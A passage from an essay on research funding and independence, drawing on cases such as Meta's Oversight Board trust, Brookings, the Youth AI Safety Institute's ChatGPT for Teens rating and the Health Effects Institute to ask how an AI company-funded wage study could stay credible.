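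The foundation had said it expected more donors, but PMI remained the only one. Tobacco Tactics reports that BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, returned its grant and that the University of Cape Town declined further money after staff in its health faculty objected. These critics were independent of the tobacco industry but not neutral about it. The Bath researchers belong to STOP, an industry watchdog that Bloomberg Philanthropies launched partly in response to the foundation.

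#### A new name and a final payment

In autumn 2023 the foundation announced the end of the pledge. PMI made a final payment of $122.5 million, enough for seven more years at the $17.5 million it had paid that July. The foundation's new president, Clifford Douglas, had led tobacco control work at the American Cancer Society. Asian Trader's *Formerly Philip Morris-backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry* reports that the foundation would no longer take industry money, hoping to win credibility with tobacco control advocates. In May 2024 it became Global Action to End Smoking.

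Legg notes in a later addition to *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s rebrand is imminent* (2023) that the renamed body was still funded entirely by PMI. STOP's *Analysis of Global Action to End Smoking’s Tax Returns* (2025) calls the change "business as usual" and maintains that the group's work still supports the tobacco industry.

The final payment did make an important difference, though, because PMI can't withhold money it has already paid. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees* notes that in 2024 the organisation invested most of its remaining money in corporate bonds and US government debt. Unless the final grant came with conditions, the directors can now fund research that PMI would dislike without losing next year's income. It is hard to tell whether they will. In June 2025 the organisation announced a restructuring and the departure of Douglas and two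 other senior staff.

### The Oversight Board trust

The charter of Meta's Oversight Board binds its founder more tightly, at least over money. The board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta has committed to following those decisions. Although the board is not a research body, Meta faced much the same difficulty as a company that sets up a research institute, since it was paying people to criticise it and wanted the public to believe them.

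In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust in Delaware, and the Oversight Board later announced another $150 million. Meta can't revoke the trust, and the trustees can pay for the board's work without asking the company. For tax reasons, Meta can swap the trust's assets for others, but the trustees must be satisfied that the replacements are worth the same. PMI, by contrast, kept most of the money it had pledged until each payment fell due.

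An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse the money. Facebook made what Business Law Today (2019) calls "rather creative" use of a Delaware law that allows a trust to have a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so Facebook's users are not beneficiaries. The purpose is legally non-charitable, so the trust seems to fall outside the attorney general's usual role of protecting charities. Delaware law does allow an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to the purpose.

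Meta appoints the trustees of the Oversight Board's trust and picks their chair, who breaks ties. Meta can't dismiss board members directly, because only the trust's side can end their contracts. If Meta disliked a decision, it would have to replace the trustees and hope the new ones removed the members responsible.

Changing the trustees has become easier. Under the original deed, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), most trustees served for five years, and Meta could make a trustee resign without giving a reason during one six-month period per term. The deed as amended in December 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025) sets a first term of two years and later terms of three. Meta can force a trustee out in the last six months of any term and also at the start of each later term, in a period that the amendments appear to have extended from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can remove a reappointed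 trustee during 18 months out of every 36, compared with 6 out of every 60 under the original deed.

Both versions also let Meta remove a trustee if anyone has formally accused them of serious misconduct in a complaint to police in any country, whether or not the accusation is true.

The trustees had to approve the shorter terms, since neither they nor Meta can amend the deed alone. Their reasons are unclear, but they were relying on Meta for the next contribution. The tobacco foundation had a better amendment clause, because its directors could rewrite their rules without PMI's consent. Meta's veto also affects the Oversight Board's future work. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the board wants to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents, and that Meta has not moved this forward.

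A trust can still run out of money, and apart from certain insurance costs, the deed doesn't oblige Meta to contribute anything more. The trustees can recommend further funding, but Meta can refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, what remains goes to organisations, chosen jointly by Meta and the trustees, that protect free expression.

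Meta has kept funding the board so far. In April 2025 the board sharply criticised the company for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration. In May 2026 the board announced that Meta would fund it through 2028. It is encouraging that the board kept its only significant funder after criticising one of that company's major decisions. However, Meta had not yet handed over all the money for 2028, and the two were still discussing the board's future.

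An AI company could fund the wage study through a similar trust, paying in the institute's whole five-year budget on the first day. The economists could then publish in the second year without putting the next three years' salaries at risk, but they would have to ask the company for more money in the fifth year.

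## Editorial guarantees

Even with five years' money already in a trust, the economists would need to know who has the last word on the wage study. The grant agreement might still let the company read the draft, hold it up or cut it. An editorial guarantee is a promise about who decides what researchers study, conclude and publish. The possible terms, from the strongest for the researcher to the weakest, are:

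1. The researcher decides alone: the company reads the wage study when everyone else does.
2. The funder may comment: the company sees the draft first and can suggest changes, which the economists are free to ignore.
3. The funder may delay: the company can hold the paper back for a set period.
4. The funder may redact: the company can take out certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, but can't stop the rest.
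5. The funder may veto: nothing appears without the company's consent.

The order is only rough, because a delay with no time limit works as a veto, and a right to remove anything "commercially sensitive" could cover the wage estimate itself.

### What funders can do with a draft

A funder's comments can improve a paper. For example, the company's staff might notice that the economists had counted free trials as purchases. But the economists know that the company will also decide on their next grant, and readers can't tell which sentences changed after the company saw them. *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence*, a New York Times investigation also published by WGBH (2016), drew on documents from more than a dozen think tanks. Some had shown drafts to donors, whose opinions then helped shape the final reports. An institute can reduce this problem with little effort by taking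 comments only in writing and publishing them with the paper.

Patents give funders a legitimate reason to delay publication, because a company that publishes an invention before filing can lose its patent rights. Some delays have less legitimate reasons. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 American scientists. About one in five had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and 28% of those said one reason was to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The wage study contains nothing to patent, but a six-month delay might give the company time to release a new version of the product and dismiss the study as out of date.

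Redaction makes sense when researchers use a company's confidential data, and METR has left some details out of its published reports on AI companies for this reason. The danger is a contract that defines too broadly what the company may remove. It helps if the contract limits removals to a short, specific list and lets researchers mark each cut. A note such as "the company removed a table of adoption figures here" at least lets readers know what to ask for.

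The best-known case in medicine of a sponsor vetoing publication concerned Synthroid, a thyroid drug. Its manufacturer paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions, under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four worked equally well. The medical journal *JAMA* accepted the paper and planned to print it in January 1995, but Dong withdrew it after the company threatened to sue and the university's lawyers declined to defend the researchers. Company staff then published a critical reanalysis of Dong's data. The original paper came out in 1997, after press coverage and pressure from the drug regulator.

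### Contracts and journal rules in medicine

Other company-initiated trials also restricted publication, as Dong's contract did. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues, in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), read the protocols of 44 such trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the investigators' right to publish. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers mentioned these limits.

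In a larger study from 2016, Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues found 456 trial protocols that described a publication agreement with a company. In 393 of these, the company had the right to review the manuscript or to block it. That figure doesn't separate the two rights, even though a right to review is only a nuisance while a right to block can suppress a paper.

Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert (2005) surveyed the administrators who handle clinical trial contracts at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish it. However, half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses. The first draft is a surprising concession, since whoever writes it largely decides what the paper is about. The administrators were describing what they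 would accept, which may differ from what their universities had signed.

Journal editors have tried to enforce better terms by setting conditions for publication. In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several of the leading journals, announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They did accept a review period of perhaps 30 to 60 days so that sponsors could file patents. The committee now tells authors to avoid agreements with any sponsor, including nonprofits, that interfere with their access to the data or their ability to publish independently.

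The editors' rule gives a company some reason not to demand a veto, because it signs the contract before it knows the results. If it insists on one, it may be unable to publish a favourable trial in a prestigious journal. But editors never see a paper that a sponsor has already stopped, and they rely on authors to describe their contracts honestly. AI companies also need journals less than drug companies do, because they can publish economic research on their own websites without an editor asking about the contract.

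### Brookings's promise

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, takes no positions of its own. Under its research policy, scholars "retain final authority and responsibility for their work", including its methodology, analysis, conclusions and presentation. This is close to the strongest term on the list. Scholars may consult donors who know a subject, but the policy gives donors no power to delay, cut or block a paper.

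Brookings makes this editorial guarantee to the public, but says at the foot of the same page that its policies create no "legal or contractual rights or duties". It can also change those policies. A scholar whose paper Brookings shelved would need another basis for a legal claim, perhaps an employment contract.

Brookings signs a firmer version with its donors. Talbott (2016), its president at the time, published the clause it used in gift agreements in *New York Times Allegations and Response*. The clause gives Brookings scholars the "final determinations" about the work a gift supports, including the research agenda, content, distribution of publications and choice of staff. A donor who signed this would find it hard to demand the money back over an unwelcome conclusion, but a scholar would normally depend on Brookings to enforce the clause.

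Brookings says on its page for funders that it refuses money for proprietary research and doesn't let corporate donors stay anonymous. Its trustees and leaders promise to defend scholars' independence "even if funders disagree with their findings or conclusions".

Donors can still pay for one project and not another, suggest topics, speak at events, talk to scholars while the work is under way, and stop giving. The gift clause gives scholars control of the agenda only for work the gift supports, and a donor who dislikes the agenda can decline to give. Rachel Stohl, a researcher at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, told the reporters that a potential backer for work on military drones wanted to know whether she would criticise drones, and said, "We are not interested in funding something that says drones are bad." An editorial guarantee would not have helped Stohl, because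 she and the backer had not yet made an agreement that could include one.

The two policy pages also don't cover whose contracts Brookings renews. Talbott said in The Washington Post's *At fast-growing Brookings, donors may have an impact on research agenda* (2014) that he never wanted to lose an expert who didn't want to raise money. That is a decent principle, but if an expert's subject attracts no donors, the salary still has to be paid from other funds.

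### The 2014 investigation of Brookings

The Washington Post looked at how donors' interests matched what Brookings published, and the clearest example was marijuana. In November 2012, a lawyer working with Peter Lewis, an insurance billionaire who wanted to legalise the drug, visited Brookings. Until then, Brookings had co-hosted one seminar on the subject. Within about two years, its scholars had produced at least 20 seminars, papers and opinion pieces considering legalisation, and Lewis had given Brookings $500,000.

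None of this broke the guarantee. Jonathan Rauch, one of the scholars, said that finding a funder let the researchers do "just what we wanted to do", and there is no reason to doubt it. But Lewis wanted people in Washington to talk about legalisation, and they did. Ed Kutler, a lobbyist who advises clients on think tanks, said, "You can buy attention, but not a point of view or an outcome." Attention may be enough for an AI company that would rather people talked about productivity than wages.

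A study from the Metropolitan Policy Program, the part of Brookings that works on cities, came closer to a bought conclusion. In 2010, local boosters of a railway between Atlanta and Macon, Georgia, agreed to pay Brookings and contributing researchers $200,000 for a study of its economic impact. The study forecast large benefits. Philanthropy Daily puts the payment to Brookings at $60,000, which may have been its share of the total. It also reports that Brookings never posted the study on its website, but that copies with the Brookings logo circulated widely in Georgia. The programme's director, Bruce Katz, called the study "an isolated case" and said it had not met Brookings's standards for review.

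If that explanation is true, the strongest term on the list has a weakness. Giving scholars the final word keeps the donor from changing a study, but it doesn't make anyone else check it. An institute that wants the work its clients pay for to be reliable needs a reviewer who has no stake in the fee.

Philanthropy Daily thought the Post's evidence showed that Brookings's firewalls mostly held. It pointed to Tom Loveless, a Brookings scholar who repeatedly criticised Common Core, a set of American school standards, even though the Gates Foundation, a major supporter of the standards, donated to Brookings's education programme. Brookings also told the Post that it had lost a longtime Turkish donor over an event that included a Kurdish official. Both examples suggest that scholars could annoy a donor, but the second also shows that Brookings can lose funding as a result.

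### The 2016 investigation of Brookings

Two years later, The New York Times and its partner, the New England Center for Investigative Reporting, had thousands of pages of internal Brookings documents, many from the Metropolitan Policy Program. They focused on a few corporate donors.

Lennar, a large home builder that was redeveloping a former naval shipyard in San Francisco, gave Brookings $400,000 starting in 2010. Katz wrote to the company that July about a "mutually beneficial relationship". In 2014, while seeking another $50,000, Brookings offered to "provide public validation of San Francisco's efforts" through media coverage. It also made Kofi Bonner, the Lennar executive in charge of the shipyard, a nonresident senior fellow.

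JPMorgan Chase gave Brookings $15.5 million, most of it for a joint project on trade between cities called the Global Cities Initiative. According to WGBH, the contract left Brookings in control of its reports' conclusions and barred it from contacting anyone to win business for the bank. Yet in a 2013 memo about a dinner for JPMorgan executives, someone at Brookings wrote that staff needed to get better at "tying it back to JPMC". In a 2014 memo, Brookings counted more than 100 media mentions of the project's events and noted that 90% named JPMorgan.

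Brookings first denied the allegations. *Prestigious Think Tank Says It's Not Pandering to Corporate Donors* (Geier, 2016) quotes a statement in which Brookings called the line between research and lobbying "always clear, hard, and recognized" and accused the reporters of taking phrases from informal drafts out of context.

Talbott conceded more in a detailed reply later that week. He agreed that some wording in the 2014 memorandum with Lennar was "inappropriate" because it gave the impression that scholars would validate the project in return for money. He wrote that Brookings should have disclosed Lennar's funding more consistently and found an independent way to check its choice of the shipyard as a model project in 2011. He added that Brookings had not renewed Bonner's one-year post, because of concerns about the appearance of a conflict, and had tightened its rules in 2015, before the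 reporters showed it the documents.

Talbott disputed most of the other points. He said that Brookings had chosen the shipyard from many applications, and that planning organisations with no stake in Brookings's finances had also praised it. The Times had linked Brookings's research on rooftop solar power to money from a Lennar subsidiary that sells solar panels. Talbott replied that the subsidiary's only gift, $50,000 in January 2016, went to a different programme, and that the solar researchers didn't know about it. An outside tax lawyer had found that Brookings reported the payments from Lennar, JPMorgan and Hitachi correctly.

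Hitachi, the Japanese conglomerate, is probably Brookings's best example of editorial independence from a donor. Hitachi gave $1.8 million over a decade, and an internal memo recorded that Brookings had reviewed the company's American marketing and sales strategy. Talbott described this as comments on a draft paper about "smart cities", which use digital technology to run their services. Meanwhile, the programme's scholars were publishing work arguing that cities had gone wrong by putting technology first and relying on private companies, which was awkward for Hitachi because it sold the technology.

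The Times had reported that donors saw drafts and that their opinions shaped final reports. Talbott answered that Brookings scholars don't share drafts "in order to help corporate lobbying efforts" and that scholars always have the final say. Neither statement rules out showing a donor a draft. He also said the reporters had no evidence that their charge applied to any Brookings work.

He may well have been right about that, because the documents on Lennar and JPMorgan mostly concern publicity, events and titles, which a guarantee about research doesn't cover well. Making Bonner a fellow or inviting a donor to speak on a panel doesn't change a paper's conclusions. The gift clause did forbid Brookings staff to "promote the interests of any donor", but Brookings had to decide whether its own staff were doing so. Katz helped to run the programme, took part in its research and wrote to the donors.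 A promise that scholars will have the final word offers little protection when the scholar also raises the money and wants to please the donor.

The AI company's economists would be in a similar position if they had to find their own funding. Nobody at the company would need to ask them to soften the wage study, because they would already be thinking about doing so when they drafted their next funding proposal.

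### The Open Markets team at New America

New America parted with Barry Lynn and the Open Markets team in 2017, but it did not permanently remove Lynn's statement praising the European Union's fine on Google. The statement disappeared from the think tank's website in June and was back within hours. A few days later, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that the team would have to leave.

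Lynn said New America had expelled the team for criticising Google, which paid many of its bills. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired the think tank's board until recently.

Slaughter told Lynn that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work". She blamed his repeated refusal to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality, and said she had spent two months trying to negotiate a friendly separation in which Open Markets would become an independent organisation. Google said it had played no part and respected the personnel decisions of the groups it funded.

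Slaughter's 2016 email about "imperiling funding for others" fits both explanations of her split with Lynn. She sent it while Open Markets was preparing a conference on monopolies, so she was worried about Google's money at least a year before the statement on the fine. It also fits her claim that they fell out over how he dealt with colleagues, since she said he was putting their budgets at risk. Both could be true, and an institute's president can easily come to see a researcher who upsets funders as a bad colleague.

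If New America had adopted Brookings's policy word for word, Lynn would have had final authority over the statement, which he more or less did, and Google would have had no right to change it. Slaughter could still have ended his employment the same week. The guarantee would have covered the statement but not his job, and losing the job affected everything he might write next. Google also didn't need to break a gift agreement, because New America made the decision to dismiss the team.

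To protect their jobs, researchers need a contract for a fixed number of years, dismissal only for stated reasons, and a right of appeal to someone outside the institute's management. Academic tenure is the best-known version. These protections also make it harder to remove people who do poor work or are impossible to work with, which may be why few think tanks offer them. A less restrictive option for the institute is to let departing researchers take their grants, data and unfinished papers with them.

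Lynn's team found other funders and continued as a separate nonprofit, the Open Markets Institute. A junior economist who lost a job after the wage study might find it much harder to continue their work.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute tests AI products that children use and publishes ratings of them, on the model of car crash tests. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit best known for advising parents on films and apps, launched it in May. The Institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, philanthropists and family foundations. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) wished the Institute luck but was sceptical of "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors".

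The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges on its home page, *We're crash-testing AI*, that it tests some of its funders' products. It says it is solely responsible for its standards, research and evaluations and has "complete editorial independence over published results".

In *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the Youth AI Safety Institute says it asks a product's maker for information before testing and completes the assessment whether or not the company answers. The company sees the findings before publication but may not approve or edit them. The Institute considers feedback on factual matters and notes in the report if the company has changed the product in the meantime.

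These are the second-strongest terms on the list because funders may comment but have no stated right to delay, redact or veto. The Institute gives no deadline for comments and doesn't promise to publish them. It also hasn't published its grant agreements on these pages, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have accepted the terms in writing.

#### The ChatGPT for Teens rating

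The Institute's guarantee was seriously tested within five months. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Institute had already tested ChatGPT that summer, and it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 7 October, gave the product the Institute's worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

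ChatGPT had failed to refer teenagers to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent's account received no alert. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play.

OpenAI disputed the methods, telling Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This is a fair objection, and the published summary doesn't clearly answer it. The Institute received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations and inferred that alerts depend on an account's history. But those accounts had also had time to link, so OpenAI's explanation fits the same result.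 Questions like this are a good reason to let companies comment on a draft. It would help to know whether OpenAI raised the point before publication and how the Institute replied.

Some of the other objections were about what the product should do. OpenAI said it intended teenagers to be able to leave Study Mode, which gives hints instead of answers, even during the hours their parents had set for it. The Institute counted this as a failure. A researcher with the final word is entitled to make that judgement, and OpenAI may publicly disagree with it.

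The methods are disputed, but the Institute published a finding that was about as unwelcome as it could be to the company tied to one of its main funders. That is better evidence of independence than any wording on a website, though it is only one case, and the funders haven't yet had to show how they will respond. The Institute also tests its funders' rivals. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by May, Common Sense had rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk", ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools "high risk", and xAI's Grok "unacceptable". Google and xAI aren't listed as funders, but OpenAI's foundation is, so the ratings don't simply favor funders.

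#### What the Institute's guarantee leaves out

Common Sense's spokespeople have sometimes promised more than the Institute puts in writing. CNN reported that, according to Common Sense, funders would have no say in the Institute's "operation or research". "Operation" would include hiring, budgets and the choice of products to test. Bruce Reed, who heads Common Sense's AI work, made a narrower claim that is closer to the written version. He told Hendrix only that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes.

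The Institute operates under Common Sense Media, whose managers and directors presumably control its staff and budget. A board of advisers guides the Institute, and Common Sense Media bars funders' current employees and affiliates from that board. This keeps Anthropic's staff from advising on how to test Claude. But advisers normally can't hire or dismiss anyone, and the published rule doesn't cover Common Sense Media's managers and directors.

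Common Sense Media and OpenAI began working together on AI guidelines and educational materials in January 2024, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). Common Sense Media's page *Progress happens when everyone's at the table* still lists OpenAI as a partner. In January 2026, the two agreed to back a joint California ballot measure on children's use of AI, after each had proposed its own.

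Common Sense Media promises on its *Partner with us* page that partnerships and funding never influence its ratings. On the same page, it offers companies advice on parental controls, one of the features the Institute had just criticised in ChatGPT. The parent organisation could therefore lose a partner as well as a donor over a bad rating. The Koret Foundation's *Grantee in the News* (2025) described Common Sense as a $34 million organisation with lucrative technology partnerships, before it took on an institute with a budget of $20 million a year.

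The Institute's head, Tom Siegel, told Fried that the August launch felt like "a marketing announcement" without the engineering to back it up. The published terms don't protect his job or the jobs of the people who ran the tests, and they don't require the OpenAI Foundation to renew its grant.

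## Diversified, pooled and endowed funding

An institute usually can't make a funder renew a grant, but it can survive losing that funder if it has enough income from other sources and enough savings.

### Concentration and survival time

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for an institute's funders:

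C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one funder's share of the income. An institute with a single funder scores 1. If one funder provides 80% and four others provide 5% each, the score is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65. Five equal funders give 5 × 0.04 = 0.20.

Squaring gives large funders most of the weight. If the institute replaced its four small funders with 200 donors giving 0.1% each, it could report 201 sources of income but would still score 0.64.

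Survival time is how long the institute can keep spending at its current rate after a funder leaves. It equals the institute's reserve divided by the yearly income it has lost. Suppose the institute spends $10 million a year and has $4 million saved. Losing the 80% funder costs it $8 million a year, so the reserve lasts six months, and many foundations take longer than that to decide on a large grant. Losing a 20% funder costs it $2 million a year, so the reserve lasts two years, or the institute could cut its spending by a fifth and continue indefinitely.

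The economists who wrote the wage study would much rather work at the second institute. But even there, the director might tone down a paper to avoid having to replace $2 million. The calculation gives the largest loss an institute could survive, but a nervous director may give in over a much smaller one. The reserve also has to be money the institute is free to spend, which excludes its buildings and most gifts for particular projects.

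### The Santa Fe Institute

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) in New Mexico studies complex systems, such as ecosystems, cities and markets, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their separate parts. A group of mostly Los Alamos National Laboratory physicists founded it in 1984. It has no parent company and has a reputation for drawing on many funding sources. The institute's *SFI In Depth* lists individual donors, foundations, member companies and government science agencies among its funders.

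Grant's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* reports that in 2008 about two thirds of SFI's money was private and one third came from government grants. The private donors were less varied than they looked, because the financial crisis threatened most of them at once. SFI's president, Geoffrey West, froze salaries, suspended renovations and renegotiated visiting scientists' fees as a precaution.

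More recent tax filings, recorded in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*, show annual contributions of between $7 million and $20 million from 2013 to 2020. Contributions then jumped to $53.9 million in 2021, fell to $8.4 million in 2022 and $7.5 million in 2023, and rose to $47.3 million in 2024. The institute therefore received 86% of its contributions for 2021 to 2024 in just two of those years. American charities generally record a multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it, so each jump could be one or two big gifts paid over several years.

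The filings don't name the donors, and SFI keeps a donor's name private on request unless the law requires disclosure. Foundations, however, have to list the grants they make on their tax returns. Grantable's *Santa Fe Institute* uses these returns to identify 42 grantmakers that gave SFI $8.9 million between 2019 and 2025, led by the McKinnon Family Foundation with $2.8 million. But SFI reported about $134 million in contributions from 2019 to 2024, so these grants account for only about 7% of the total, and the McKinnon Family Foundation is probably not SFI's largest source of contributions.

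Government money has become a small part of SFI's revenue, below 5% in 2024 according to Impala's *Santa Fe Institute*, an automated profile and so a weak source. Huge gifts lowered the percentage that year, and in an ordinary year the same sum could have been as much as a quarter of SFI's income. Even so, SFI's funding is probably much more concentrated than its list of sources suggests.

However, SFI had net assets of $84.4 million at the end of 2024, equal to about five years' spending, although some of that may be buildings, unpaid pledges or money that donors have reserved for particular purposes. In 2023 its net assets fell by $33.5 million, although its spending exceeded its income by only $7.4 million. A reduced pledge or a fall in the value of investments could account for some of the difference. An institute that counts pledges as savings may run out of money sooner than it expects.

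#### Donors and member companies

Some of the Santa Fe Institute's (SFI's) main donors also govern it. The institute's *SFI Board of Trustees names new Chair and Vice-Chair* (2025) announced that its new chair was Ian McKinnon, an investor who has made several large gifts with his wife. McKinnon first heard of SFI from the investors Michael Mauboussin and Bill Miller, both former chairs. The new vice-chair, Sam Peters, used to work for Miller, who also endowed the professorship held by SFI's president, David Krakauer.

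Miller can't cut off an endowment SFI already has, so these gifts give him less power than a yearly grant of the same value would. But if this circle of investors lost confidence in the president, SFI could lose donors and board support at the same time. There is no sign of that now, as the board has just renewed Krakauer's contract for five years.

Miller credits SFI with some very profitable ideas. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Bill Miller inaugurates namesake campus* (2019), he bought Bitcoin at $200 after a 2015 symposium on money that he had organised with Krakauer. He later gave $5 million of the proceeds towards a second campus. An investor looking for ideas mostly wants them to be right. That interest is healthier than an AI company's interest in the wage study, but it becomes less healthy once the investor owns what SFI is studying.

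Companies can pay a yearly fee to join the Santa Fe Institute (SFI)'s Applied Complexity Network, which has more than 25 member organisations. According to SFI's *Applied Complexity*, members help organise meetings, share five free places at the summer school, and can commission courses for their staff. A company can also send a small team to a workshop where SFI picks the theories and scholars to suit that company's problems. A member that co-hosts a meeting can stop SFI from sharing the video with other members.

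The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) governs this work by three "laws", set out in *Office of Applied Complexity*. Work for companies must benefit the science and never distort it, and the staff who explain the science to companies must leave some questions to the scientists. SFI adds that its academic community decides how research is "directed and executed". This is a good editorial guarantee, but SFI doesn't say who would enforce it. Researchers can also make their own agreements with companies, on terms the two sides choose, including confidentiality.

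The fees probably don't give companies much financial power over SFI. Its income from services, where membership fees would normally appear, was only $1.2 million in 2024. Some companies may also have made donations, which the filings would count as contributions.

#### How money shaped SFI's research

Two historical studies suggest that funding influenced what SFI studied, though neither gives any sign that a donor altered a finding. The founders had planned to bring together leading people from different fields and see what emerged. They soon ran short of money and came to rely on a few corporate and philanthropic funders, as the historian Erik Baker explains in *Erik Baker on entrepreneurs, libertarians, 'philanthrocapitalists' and the Santa Fe Institute* (History of the Human Sciences, 2021). SFI then concentrated on "complex adaptive systems", which organise themselves without anyone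 in charge, and became more interested in management and economics. Libertarian donors liked the parallel between these systems and free markets, and encouraged the scientists to develop it.

Baker openly criticizes the politics that came out of this. By his own account, though, the scientists were working on these systems before the libertarian donors arrived, so the donors may have strengthened an existing interest more than they created one. He adds in *The ultimate think tank* (2022) that funders can value the social world around a research institute as much as its ideas. SFI's member meetings fit that description well.

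A shortage of money can also narrow research. According to *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025), the founders of the Santa Fe Institute (SFI) wanted a huge campus between Los Alamos and Santa Fe with facilities for every discipline. They could afford only a small building in a residential area, where the neighbours and the town objected to hazardous equipment. Li Vigni gives this as one reason SFI and the many institutes that copied it work almost entirely with computer models. Another is that SFI's founders were physicists, who already liked such models.

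### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies how air pollution affects health, has only two main funders. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up together in 1980 because neither trusted research that the other had paid for. Each normally provides about half of the institute's core budget. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million.

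Two equal funders give a concentration of 0.50, well above 0.20, and if either left, the institute in the earlier example would have about ten months to replace it. But the sum doesn't reflect funders' differing interests. The Institute's two funders usually want different answers, because the EPA has to defend its pollution limits in court and vehicle makers have to pay to meet them. A study that leaned towards one would give the other a reason to complain or leave, so the Institute has a financial interest in satisfying both.

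Adding more vehicle makers wouldn't make much difference. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) records that 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers were paying the industry's share. If each had paid the same amount, counting them separately would lower the concentration to 0.26. But the 24 companies wanted the same thing on most questions about exhaust, so 0.50 is the better measure.

#### Separate research and review committees

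The Institute's structure keeps both funders away from individual studies. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board's members. According to slides by the Health Effects Institute, the board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition. The Review Committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary, which the Institute publishes with the results, whether or not they show harm.

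Splitting the work between two committees means the people judging a study didn't choose it. The Research Committee might be reluctant to admit that it had spent several years' money on a weak project. A second committee might have caught the weaknesses in Brookings's Georgia railway study. For the wage study, it could tell readers whether the economists had measured wages properly, without the company having to ask.

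#### The Six Cities reanalysis

The Institute's best-known project tested the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993 after following about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, the researchers found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the original data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

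Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The Institute chose a team that had not worked on the original study, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Harvard gave the team access to the data. The team first checked the records against the published results, then tested alternative statistical methods and other possible explanations, such as income and climate. In 2000 it reported a difference in death rates of 28%, close to the original 26%. It also found that the effect was stronger among people with less education.

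Vehicle makers had helped to fund an institute that confirmed one of the most expensive findings their industry had faced. The Institute has also published results that favoured the industry. In 2002, researchers it funded discovered that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the daily effect of particles on deaths in American cities. Their corrected estimate was roughly a third to a half lower, and the Institute published the revised analyses with a commentary.

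The political dispute continued after the reanalysis. In 2018 the EPA proposed a rule to limit its use of studies whose underlying data weren't public, which could have excluded the Six Cities study. A court threw out the final version in 2021.

Joint funding by industry and government protects independence less if the government comes to share industry's interests. A government that wants more drilling may agree with the oil companies about which questions to leave alone, so Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) goes too far when it says that joint funding "ensures independence and impartiality". An institute with two funders also has little time to adjust if one of them loses interest. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was closing its Office of Research and Development, one of the offices that Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists as a funder.

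A similar institute for AI would need a substantial funder with an opposing interest. For the wage study, this could be a labour ministry or a large trade union. The union might want the study to find falling wages as much as the company wants it not to, which is why the institute would need both. Another AI company wouldn't be suitable because, although rival developers may disagree about whose model is safer, none of them wants a study to find that AI products lower wages.

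### Pooled company money in AI

The Partnership on AI, whose board has equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, got 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy. It treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, so a company can't direct that money to one programme and withhold it from another. Its first company funders were Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and each company that joins as a partner now makes a yearly contribution.

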